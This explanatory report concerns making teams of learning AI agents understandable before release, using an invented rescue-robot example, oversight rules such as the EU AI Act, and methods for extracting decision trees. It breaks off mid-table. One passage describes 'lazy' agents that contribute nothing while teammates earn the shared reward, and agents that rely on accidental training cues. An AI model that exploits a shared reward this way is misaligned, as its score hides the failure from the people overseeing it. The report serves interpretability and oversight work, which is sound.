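# Making the behaviour of AI agents understandable before deployment

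## What it means to understand AI agents that act together

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Such agents steer vehicles, move goods around warehouses, play games and carry out tasks on computers. When several agents share a job, engineers often let them learn to cooperate instead of writing rules for who does what. The agents practise, usually in simulation, and the engineers score the results. A team trained this way can perform well even when the people who build, supervise or rely on it cannot say what it will do next or why.

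Whether anyone has a duty to close that gap before release is partly a legal question. Agents built on language models raise separate problems because they do much of their work in words. The difficulty is clearest in teams of agents that learn by reward.

### Learning by reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent at each step receives an observation, which may show only part of its environment's true state, and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that the designers have arranged to be high when things go as they want. The policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) follows the usual notation, in which π is the policy, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the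 policy to raise the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so an agent can learn to accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) explains that the learning algorithm uses rewards during training to compare policies, but the agents do not need rewards to act. Someone who has studied the reward therefore knows what training favoured, but may still have little idea what the policy does. The policy is usually a neural network, a large set of unlabelled numerical weights.

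### Four robots and an operator

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) describes a search-and-rescue mission in which robots follow learned policies and a human operator in the field has to understand them. A small version of this mission, with invented numbers, illustrates the ideas.

Four robots, numbered 1 to 4, enter a smoke-filled building with four jobs to do:

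- Job A is to put out a fire in the corridor. One robot can do it.
- Job B is to clear rubble from the stairwell. Two robots must work on it at the same moment.
- Job C is to carry out the victim behind the rubble. It also takes two robots, and it has to wait for B.
- Job D is to carry out a second victim from the east room. One robot can do it, once the fire is out.

Each robot has six actions. At each step it can move one square north, south, east or west, work on the job in front of it, or wait. Its sensors reach two squares, and it cannot send messages to the other robots. The team earns 10 points for each victim rescued and 2 each for putting out the fire and clearing the rubble, and loses half a point per step. A mission ends when all four jobs are done or after 30 steps, which is short enough to set γ to 1. A team that finishes everything in 18 steps scores 24 − 9 = 15 points. A team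 that never clears the rubble can complete only A and D, so it runs all 30 steps and scores at most 12 − 15 = −3. The operator watches from outside, using a map of the robots' positions and finished jobs, and can redirect any robot or stop all four.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents by reward in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. When the agents also share a single reward, as here, the problem is cooperative. Amato sorts the methods by who has which information, and when. Under central training and control, one controller gathers all four robots' observations and picks all four actions. This is equivalent to a single agent controlling four robots, and it assumes fast, free and perfect communication. Under fully decentralised learning, each robot learns separately, using any single-agent method, and treats its teammates as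 part of the environment.

The most common arrangement, central training with decentralised execution, combines the two. The four robots work this way. During training, the algorithm may use anything available in the simulator, including the true state of the building and the other robots' policies, but afterwards each robot acts on its own local observations. "Robot 1 turned left because the victim was behind the wall" may therefore explain why left turns were rewarded in training, but the victim's location cannot have triggered the turn if robot 1 had no way to detect the victim.

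A robot's policy also typically depends on its history, the record of what it has observed and done so far. The policy of robot *i*, π*ᵢ*(*aᵢ* | *hᵢ*), is the probability that it takes action *aᵢ* given history *hᵢ*, and the probability of a joint action is the product of the four robots' probabilities. Two robots with the same policy, standing in identical corridors, can act differently because one of them passed something ten steps earlier, which the operator's map does not show.

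### Four things called understanding

Suppose robot 3 stops beside the rubble and stays there. Several people might claim to understand this, and mean quite different things.

A developer may be able to read a robot's entire policy, which might include a line such as "if rubble is in range and no other robot is, wait". She still cannot say why the robot is waiting now, since several lines end in "wait" and she does not have its sensor readings. She also cannot say what it will do next, because that depends on three other policies as well. Rules can be hard to interpret even when people have all the facts. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people formal rules for a team of agents in a grid-based game of capture the flag, and asked whether any plan obeying the rules would win. On average, people chose the right one of three possible answers 45% of the time. Rewriting the formulas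 as English text or decision trees made no significant difference, and people were about as confident when wrong as when right. The rules were constraints on plans rather than learned policies, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it gives some reason to doubt that people will understand a policy just because they can read it.

Explaining one decision is different from predicting what an agent will do. After the mission, an engineer with access to the log may learn that robot 3 waited because its sensors registered no other robot. The engineer can learn this even if the policy is an unreadable network, and still not know what the robot does when two others are in range. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the same distinction using a delivery robot that fails to deliver its parcel. The paper's concern is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, which an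 explanation after the event does not establish.

People can predict an agent's behaviour without being able to read its policy or knowing the reason for the behaviour. An operator who has watched forty simulated missions may correctly predict every time, without knowing why, that robot 3 will wait at the rubble until a partner comes or time runs out. She still does not trust the team with the stairwell, because the behaviour she can predict is a failure. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability for this reason.

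A fire chief may trust a team of robots because they did well last month, even though he has seen no policy or log and could not say which robot goes where. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) ties trust to anticipation. On its account, trusting that a model is correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones. This is a reasonable standard for trust worth having, but it describes less well how people come to trust machines. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reports a study with 200 people and a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. Trust was negatively associated with correct prediction of what the program would do. Adding explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how well people predicted it. More randomness made their predictions worse without changing how predictable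 the program felt.

People's sense that they can predict an AI's behaviour is therefore not a reliable measure of whether they can, although in the same study it did help to forecast whether they were correct. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how accurate an AI's explanations were. With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, while participants' accuracy in predicting its decisions had fallen more steeply. Both studies concern single classifiers or decision-makers, and there is no obvious reason to expect people to judge their own understanding better when four robots move at once.

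### Why a team is harder than one agent

Each robot in the building acts only on what lies within two squares and may not know what the others are doing. Boggess and colleagues note that this makes the order of events hard to recover, even from complete recordings. If robot 1 puts out the fire while robots 2 and 4 clear the rubble, and the robots share no clock, their separate logs may not show which job finished first. An explanation such as "they always do A before B" may then be a guess.

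The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. If each of four robots has six actions, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 joint actions at every step and about 1.7 million sequences over two steps. The number of possible policies grows even faster. By Amato's formula, an agent with only two possible observations and two actions, acting for three steps, has seven possible histories and so 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. Four such agents can form about 268 million different teams. These figures overstate how much a human observer has to understand, because training produced only one team and most of the 1,296 joint actions involve robots in different rooms that don't affect each other. The combinations that matter occur mostly where robots depend on one another, especially at the rubble, and an explanation that treats each robot separately leaves them out.

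What agents do at such points often depends on a convention, a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Suppose that during training, robots that find the rubble learn to wait on its north side, and the others learn to join any robot standing there. Nobody wrote this rule down, and there is no message to intercept because the robot's position is the signal. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, measured this kind of signalling in teams of pursuers chasing a faster evader. The best-coordinated teams passed up to 0.375 bits of information per step, on average, through their positions alone.

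A convention is arbitrary, so another training run may settle on a different one. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score a point only if they match. Agents that practise together settle on a lever and score every time, but agents from separate runs generally have a one-in-ten chance of matching. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, strangers should choose it because it is the only one that stands out, but partners trained for the highest joint score would never choose it.

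The same researchers found the effect in the full game of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and must rely on a limited number of hints. One kind of agent averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with its training partner but 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method, some with a slightly different network design. In one pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second". When 20 members of a board-game club each played a game with an agent trained in the ordinary way, they averaged 9.15 points. They averaged 15.75 with an agent trained with randomly relabelled card colours, which allowed fewer private codes to form. The first agent had scored about 21 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point, so playing well with similar agents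 had not made it a good partner for people.

Conventions can be studied in the card game Hanabi, where one can calculate how often a played card should fail if hints meant only what they literally say. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, subtract the actual failure rate from that figure. The difference was 26.2 percentage points for human pairs, and across five levels of learned agents it rose from 1.6, where training had confined them to literal meaning, to 21.7. This gap is an imperfect marker of conventions, since a partner who simply hints at playable cards also produces one. Still, Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, used it to block particular conventions in the agents' play and measure the effect on their score. Blocking one did little more harm than blocking equally frequent plays at random, because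 the meaning partly moved to other situations. Blocking several together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one alone added up to 0.77. If a developer disables one suspicious habit and the score does not drop, the habit may therefore still have carried information. The human players in these data come from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, but researchers had to reconstruct the agents' conventions from thousands of games.

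A second training run might have taught the robots to wait on the south side of the rubble. If robot 3 from that run joins the first team and reaches the rubble first, it may wait there alone until the mission ends on −3 points. This is a coordination failure, because each robot is competent but their choices are incompatible. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a stark example, in which robots that have learned at random to swerve left or right crash half the time when they meet robots from another run.

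Researchers test for this by cross-play, pairing agents from separate runs. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) defines the cross-play score of two trained pairs as the average of *J*(first agent of pair 1, second of pair 2) and *J*(first of pair 2, second of pair 1), where *J* is the expected return of a pairing. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses cross-play alongside trials with people. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate runs did about as well with each other as with agents from their own run, perhaps because roads already settle much of what the agents would otherwise have to settle by convention. Where cross-play scores are low, though, what people have learned about one trained team may not hold for its retrained successor.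 A single team can also vary from one mission to the next, so one recording is weak evidence of a habit.

### What people need it for

Developers need to understand agents to find faults that a good score can hide. Grupen describes "lazy" agents, which contribute little while their teammates earn the shared reward. If robot 4 idles in every mission and the other three still finish in 18 steps, the team scores 15 points, and the score doesn't show that robot 4 did nothing. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) describes another fault, in which an agent has learned to rely on an accidental cue in its training data. The agent performs well for as long as the cue holds.

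Operators need to know when to step in. Robot 3, motionless at the rubble, may be stuck, in which case leaving it there loses the team half a point per step and possibly the victim's life. But it may be doing exactly what the team depends on, and redirecting it would then break up the one manoeuvre that frees the victim. An average success rate does little to help an operator decide. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, all with an expected performance of 62.5%, whose failures are distributed differently across foggy and winding roads. A supervisor can keep a system that fails mainly in fog out of fog, but has little basis for deciding when to use one whose failures follow no pattern anyone can find. Boggess and colleagues set out to answer practical questions for operators: when certain robots do a job, why they don't do it under given conditions,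 and what they do afterwards.

End users plan their own work around the agents. A fire crew waiting to use the stairwell needs to know whether the rubble will be gone before the crew arrives, and whether two robots carrying a victim will be coming down as the crew goes up. The crew doesn't need to know the robots' policies, and has little need to know their reasons.

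## Deciding who must understand what before release

A requirement that the four robots be "understandable" can be tested only if it specifies who has to understand them and what that person should then be able to do. A testable requirement states the question the person must answer, the information they will have, the time limit and the share of answers that must be right. It also states the situations in which they must answer, since an operator may foresee everything the robots do in clear air but very little of what they do in smoke.

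### What people ask about robot teams

The questions can come from people who already work with robot teams. For *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts in software that plans collision-free routes for many robots at once. They interviewed four specialists, who between them worked on warehouses, mining, construction and computer games. They then gave ten experts a questionnaire, and stopped recruiting when the answers produced no new kinds of question.

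The final list has 23 questions, all beginning with "why". Thirteen concern the plan itself, such as why a robot waited so long at one spot, or why it is not at a given place by a given time. The others concern the plan's score, patterns that recur across many problems, the choice of algorithm and the number of robots. What people need to know depends on their job. Developers often have an idea of what the routes should look like and want to know why the planner chose others, so they can tune it. An engineer on a warehouse floor needs to understand behaviour as it happens, for instance to keep robots out of an area under repair. Managers may only want to know that the figure they care about is as good as it can be.

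The experts also suggested kinds of answer, several of which could explain why robot 3 is standing still at the rubble. It may have broken down, it may lack information about where its teammates are, or it may be in a situation unlike any in its training. An operator would respond differently in each case, so she needs an answer precise enough to identify which one applies.

To prompt criticism, the researchers showed the experts some simple automatic explanations. One program answered "why didn't this robot take the other path?" by forcing the robot onto that path, solving the whole problem again and reporting whether the overall solution got worse. Several experts objected that this answer focused on one robot and left out the effects on the others. They also said that trouble often starts with one event, such as a robot blocking a path, and spreads from there. The required questions for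 a team must therefore include some about how the agents affect one another.

The study has limits as a model for learned agents. Its participants were all experts, so the needs of warehouse engineers and game designers were described by people who work with them or build their tools. The researchers rewrote every question as a "why" question, which leaves out "what will it do next?", the question an operator most needs to answer. One interviewee, who worked on mining and construction, thought that people who share a space with robots need the robots to behave as they expect more urgently than they need explanations. The study also set no time limits or accuracy levels, so anyone writing a requirement has to add them.

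### Four audiences

The table does this for the rescue robots. It assumes each of the mission's 30 steps takes ten seconds, so a full mission lasts five minutes. All the times and percentages are illustrative.

| Who | Questions they must be able to answer | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Does every robot contribute? What makes a robot wait at the rubble? What happens if a teammate breaks down or comes from another training run? | Days, before release | 95% of predictions about missions they have not seen |
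| Operators | Will a partner join the robot that has stopped, or does it need help? What will the team do if I redirect it? | 10 seconds | 90%, counted separately for stops that need help and stops that do not |
| End users (the fire crew) | Will the stairwell be clear when we reach it? Will robots be coming down? | 3 seconds | Right in 99% of the cases where they decide it is safe to go |
| Accident investigators | What did each robot observe and do, and in what order? Would it have acted differently if it had observed something else? | Weeks | Every event that affected the outcome in its correct place, with gaps marked as unknown |

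The fire crew's threshold applies only to decisions to go, because needless waiting only delays them, while walking into two robots carrying a victim could injure someone. Investigators have the most time and the least tolerance for guessing. They also depend on choices that developers make long before any accident, such as whether the robots' logs share a clock.

Other lists of audiences are longer. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey of work on language-model agents by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, adds auditors and regulators. An engineering standard described below adds bystanders, safety certifiers and lawyers. Certifiers and lawyers mostly need evidence about the system and how its makers tested it, much of which developers and investigators produce anyway.

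### A sample requirement

For the operator's first question, a full requirement might read as follows, again with illustrative thresholds:

> Operators receive one hour of training and see only the live map. When a robot stops at the rubble, they must say within 10 seconds whether a second robot will join it within five steps. At least nine in ten of the operators tested must answer correctly in 90% of the cases where a second robot comes and 90% of the cases where none does. The test missions must include fires in places where none occurred in training, a teammate that breaks down, and a teammate from a different training run.

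Developers can derive thresholds like these from how many points each mistake loses. Suppose that no partner ever comes in one stop out of ten. If the operator notices and sends another robot, the team finishes in 24 steps and scores 12 points. If she does not, it scores −3, so missing the failure loses 15 points. Interrupting a robot whose partner is already on its way delays the mission by six steps and loses 3 points.

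An operator who never steps in then loses 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 points per stop on average. One who judges both kinds of stop correctly with probability *a* loses

(1 − *a*) × (0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 3) = 4.2 × (1 − *a*).

*a* must be above about 64% for her to do better than the operator who never steps in. At 90% she loses 0.42 points per stop. An operator who takes a minute to decide also uses up six steps and so loses 3 points, as many as for a needless interruption.

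The requirement counts the two kinds of stop separately because, with these numbers, an operator who always answers "a partner is coming" is right 90% of the time but never catches a failure.

If the operators fail, the developers still have to work out why. They might then simplify the robots' behaviour, redesign the map, train operators for longer or restrict the team's missions. Two separate problems are how many operators and missions a fair test needs and how much weight the result should carry in the decision to release.

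### What the rules require

Few existing rules are nearly this detailed. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of them. It distinguishes the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Its main duties concern systems it classes as high-risk.

Article 13, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with complete, correct and comprehensible instructions that state its intended purpose, its accuracy in testing and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could meet these duties to supply information without watching an operator use the system.

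Article 14, in the same Commission text, comes closer to requiring understanding. Providers must supply the system so that the people overseeing it are able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no test of whether the overseers have understood. An operator might know that the team sometimes fails at the rubble and still be unable to recognise the failure as it happens. Since Article 14 mentions both limitations and anomalies, a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of both abilities, but the article sets no required level for either.

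Neither article binds anyone yet. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product. The lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

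The rescue robots would probably come under different rules, because the amendment removed machinery from the products to which Articles 13 and 14 apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, machinery is the only product group removed, and toys, lifts and medical devices are still subject to the Act's own duties. Software that only makes a warehouse more efficient does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

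The same amendment weakened the more general duty in Article 4 of the Act, which had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers gave the burden on smaller firms as one reason for the change. An organisation that set its operators the sample requirement above would therefore go well beyond Article 4.

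Article 86, again in the Commission's text, lets people demand an explanation when a deployer's decision significantly harms them and rests on the output of certain high-risk systems. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that such explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. Because the right arises only after a decision, it would help a rejected loan applicant more than a fire crew that meets a robot on the stairs. It does not oblige anyone to understand a system before release, though a deployer may be unable to honour it if nobody built in the means to explain.

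It is also unclear when people can start using this right. Before the amendment, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the postponement does not mention Article 86. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk now start in December 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) separates audiences more sharply. It distinguishes explanations for people who develop, approve or investigate a system from explanations for people who use it in operation. The first group needs to know how a model works and can take time to study the evidence. Pilots and controllers need information that is relevant to the task, suitably detailed and given at the right moment. By the same reasoning, a complete record of robot 3's sensor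 readings would help a developer but not an operator with ten seconds to decide. The guidance sets out what the agency expects of applicants and is not law. However, the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components.

The engineering standard IEEE 7001 covers autonomous systems of every kind, from toys to vehicles. IEEE (2022) lists it as active, and compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) helped write the draft standard, which they describe in *IEEE P7001*. The draft sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For users of robots, level 1 is a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances, and level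 2 is an interactive version of it. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?" and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if … ?", the forward-looking question missing from Brandao and colleagues' list.

An assessor using the draft checks only whether each feature is present. A robot with a "what would you do if" function therefore reaches level 4 even if its users misread every answer, although the draft defines transparency as requiring honest information in a form meaningful to the person receiving it. The minimum is also low, since a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues accept that this may be too little for many uses, and recommend that developers choose the levels after assessing the risks. In their worked example, a maker of hospital cleaning robots records that its users do not need levels 3 and 4 because the robot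 has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. Developers of a robot team could usefully do the same, because they would then have to give a reason for leaving an audience without an explanation.

The lowest level for investigators requires a recording of the scene. Higher levels require time-stamped logs of sensor readings, commands and movements, then logs of the robot's high-level decisions and the reasons for them. A robot whose policy is a neural network may have no separate reasons to log. The draft is also worded for one robot at a time, so a team of robots could meet these levels without synchronised clocks.

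United States defence policy puts more weight on operators. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, applies to the military services and other parts of the department, so it affects manufacturers only through what the department agrees to buy. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, the directive requires training and doctrine that operators and commands use to understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. A demonstration in ideal conditions is therefore not enough. The interface must also be "readily understandable to trained operators". But the provisions that the primer quotes do not state how often operators' expectations must be correct. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every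 year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

### Whether to require understanding at all

Lawmakers stopped short of requiring proof of understanding, perhaps because of the cost, but some scholars doubt that understanding is the right thing to require. Others disagree and think that even a good explanation is not enough.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read. She points out that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the original model could replace it. The person relying on the explanation may not know which cases those are. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. In one of her examples, a short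 list of rules based on little more than age and criminal history predicted re-arrest about as well as a proprietary program used in American courts. She suggests that regulators could forbid an unreadable model wherever a readable one performs equally well.

In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that developers of language-model agent systems should treat transparency as a design requirement from the start instead of diagnosing failures afterwards. These agents plan over many steps, so a small early error can spread through all the later ones, and much of the reasoning that produced it is hidden. Zhu and colleagues do not insist on readable models, and they argue from the risks of such systems, not from measured benefits of transparency.

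The ethicist Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. London wants regulators to require the same kind of evidence that an AI system is accurate for a specified task in specified conditions, and to limit its use for anything else. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan adds that people usually want to understand a model for some further purpose, such as finding out whether it discriminates. They can often achieve that purpose more directly, for example by comparing the model's results across groups.

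A record of reliability is strong evidence as long as conditions stay the same. If the robots complete 300 test missions without a failure, and real missions resemble the tests, their developers can be about 95% confident that the robot team will fail on fewer than 1% of missions, a figure few people could reach by reading policies.

Suppose all four robots worked without fault in every test, but robot 4 then breaks down in a real building. The 300 successes don't show what will happen next. A developer with a readable policy could have found the problem in advance, because she would see that a robot alone at the rubble waits and that no line of the policy makes it give up. This is an advantage for Rudin's position, but a limited one, because the policy does not show how smoke will distort the sensor readings on which its rules depend. The developer might also not notice the missing line,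 since Siu and colleagues' participants often misjudged what followed from formal rules in front of them.

London can reply that the robots were never validated for missions with a broken teammate, so the operator should withdraw them. That is sensible advice if the operator can tell that conditions have changed, but on her map a broken robot may look exactly like one waiting for a partner. Relying on tested reliability therefore still requires somebody to understand which conditions the tests covered and to recognise in time that the team is no longer operating within them.

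A change of partners weakens the reliability argument more, because the record describes the team rather than any single agent. The Hanabi agents that did so badly with strangers had an excellent record with their original partners. For a fixed stock of robots, testing more teams may be a better safeguard than any explanation. If robots from five training runs can fill each of the four places, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible teams, and 300 missions for each comes to 187,500, which a fast simulator could well run. These tests do not help with robots that nobody has trained yet, or with a firefighter who steps in to help clear the rubble.

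Readable policies would help here if every partner had one. A developer could then see that one robot waits on the north side of the rubble while another expects to find it on the south, and correct this before the two met. But another manufacturer may not share its policy, and a firefighter has no such policy. London's comparison with medicine also supports his side less here. Doctors can prescribe a drug safely without knowing how it works, but when a patient takes two drugs that nobody has tested together, knowing how each one works is often the best warning that they may interact.

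Krishnan's point still bears on how much understanding to require. If the operator has to judge whether robot 3 is stuck, and the only reason is that the robots never give up, the developers could instead program any robot to raise an alarm after standing alone at the rubble for five steps. That might protect the victim better than an hour of training. A light at the foot of the stairs could likewise show the fire crew when to wait. Explanations can even do harm. Winfield and colleagues note that they have made some people overconfident in a model. But an alarm covers only the failure its designers thought of. When robot 4 breaks down somewhere else in the building, the operator still has to decide whether to send robot 1 after it. Doing so could save the mission or break up the pair on the stairwell, so she needs to know how the team will respond.

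## Choosing between readable policies and explanations added after training

An operator needs information about the robots' policies to predict how the robots will respond when she redirects one of them. Developers can provide this information by giving the robots an interpretable policy, which people can read directly, such as a short set of rules. Or they can leave the trained networks in control and add post hoc explanations, which are descriptions of the networks produced after training.

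A developer can read an interpretable policy directly and see the rules the robots run, so nobody has to check a separate description against the behaviour. However, a policy simple enough to read may perform worse. A post hoc explanation doesn't affect performance and works for agents that already exist but, as Rudin objected, it will sometimes be wrong.

Readable policies and post hoc explanations overlap in practice, because developers often obtain a readable policy by imitating a neural network. The imitation is an interpretable policy if it then controls the agent, and a post hoc explanation if the network stays in control. In the second case, the explanation is wrong wherever it disagrees with the network.

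### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A rescue robot's tree might first test whether rubble is in range. If not, the robot continues along the corridor. If so, a second test, whether another robot is in range, determines whether it works or waits. This tree has a depth of two because its longest path contains two tests.

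Good trees are hard to learn directly by reward. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, report that an earlier method failed even at cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Their own algorithm, VIPER, uses a trained network as the teacher. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network does this instead.
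2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add the result to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the examples, favouring states in which a wrong action would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to that set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

The first step matters because a tree trained only on the network's own missions would have examples only of situations the network gets into. One wrong turn could then take a robot into a situation the tree's training never covered.

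In the third step, the weight of a state *s* is

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min*ₐ* *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *V*(*s*) is the expected return from *s* onwards if the network chooses every action, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return if the agent first takes action *a* and the network chooses from then on. The weight is therefore the expected return lost by taking the worst action in that state. If robot 3 steps the wrong way in an open corridor, it loses two steps, or 1 point. Suppose that when robot 3 leaves the rubble just as robot 2 comes into range, robot 2 turns away for good and the mission scores −3 instead of 15. The two weights are 1 and 18, so VIPER draws the rubble example 18 times as often. A small tree contains few tests, and the weighting concentrates them on the states where the choice of action most affects the score.

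It also means that VIPER does not simply maximise agreement with the network. To show why, Bastani and colleagues built an environment in which a policy that departs from the network on a tiny fraction of steps earns nothing, while one that departs on a large share of steps earns almost the full reward.

VIPER's trees played cart-pole, the video game Pong and a simplified version of Pong perfectly. For the full game of Pong, they received the positions of the ball and paddles as numbers instead of an image. Each tree had fewer than 1,000 nodes (tests and end points).

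These trees were meant mainly for proving how a policy behaves. In the simplified Pong, a single player tries to keep a ball from passing the paddle. Bastani and colleagues wrote the tree and the laws of the ball's motion as one logical formula, and a solver searched for a starting position from which the player would lose. It found one, but after making the paddle slightly longer, they could prove that the tree never loses. Developers could try to use the same method to prove that no robot ever waits at the rubble for more than five steps, provided they had an exact model of the building and the sensors.

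Such proofs are much harder for networks. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still calls the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies a major barrier to deployment, though it also describes a fast-growing body of methods, some of which give only probabilistic guarantees. However, a policy doesn't have to be readable by people for a proof to work. A solver can handle a tree with 900 nodes that would be of little use to an operator.

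### Trees for a whole team

The simplest way to extend VIPER to a team is to apply it to one robot at a time while networks control the others. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this version IVIPER. Its weakness is that each robot's tree learns to work with networks, but after release its partners will be trees, which make different mistakes.

The second algorithm, MAVIPER, trains the trees together. The trees control all the agents while it collects examples, and then it grows each tree by one level in turn. Before choosing the next test for robot 3's tree, it estimates what the other robots' finished trees would do in each example. It discards examples in which too many trees would choose wrongly, because robot 3 gains little from the right move at the rubble if robot 2's tree sends robot 2 elsewhere. With the threshold used in the experiments, a team of four robots could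 have at most one wrong tree. MAVIPER also changes the weights, averaging the loss from robot 3's worst mistake over the actions its teammates might take.

Milani and colleagues tested the trees in three simulated games. In one, two defenders must cover two targets without giving away to an attacker which target is real. Against an attacker controlled by a network, the original network defenders covered both targets in 90% of episodes. MAVIPER's trees, limited to a depth of four, did so in 76%, and IVIPER's in 32%. The trees show that each MAVIPER defender relied mostly on the position of a different target, whereas both IVIPER defenders relied mostly on that of the real one, which may explain why IVIPER did worse.

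The loss was larger in a game in which two slow predators chase two faster prey. Predators controlled by networks touched network-controlled prey 2.54 times per episode, while those controlled by MAVIPER's depth-four trees did so 1.37 times, about half as often. But when only one agent switched to a depth-six MAVIPER tree and the others kept their networks, performance stayed above 75% of the original in all three games. A developer who tests one tree among networks may therefore underestimate how much performance will drop when the whole team switches to trees.

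Milani and colleagues assumed that people can read shallow trees, and measured only performance. A tree of depth six can have 64 end points, and someone who understands each of four such trees still has to work out what they do together. People often get this kind of inference from formal rules wrong.

These trees also choose actions from the current observation alone. A robot that needs to remember something, such as the number of steps it has waited, must receive it as an explicit input. This takes extra work, but it lets developers read what the robot remembers. A developer who noticed that no branch makes a robot stop waiting could add one that sends it to look for a partner after five steps alone. It is much harder to change a network's weights this precisely.

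### Policies that pass through named facts

In a concept policy, the first part of the network turns an observation into named facts, or concepts, such as "a teammate is near the door", and the second part chooses an action from them. A person can see which facts the policy is using at each step, but cannot read how they lead to the action, because both parts are still networks.

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), an expert chooses the concepts and supplies their true values during training. The training rewards good play and penalises wrong predictions of the concepts. In the "hard" version, all information must pass through the concepts. The "soft" version adds a channel of unnamed numbers for anything the expert left out, and a mathematical step keeps those numbers from duplicating the concepts.

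Both versions were tested in a game of tag in which defenders guard a location against an equal number of attackers. The concepts included whether an opponent was within reach, which opponent to pursue, what strategy the attackers were following, and the direction and distance of each attacker. The table gives the share of games the defenders won. For the last column, a program replaced every wrong concept value with the true one at every step.

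| Game | Ordinary network | Soft concepts | Hard concepts | Hard concepts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
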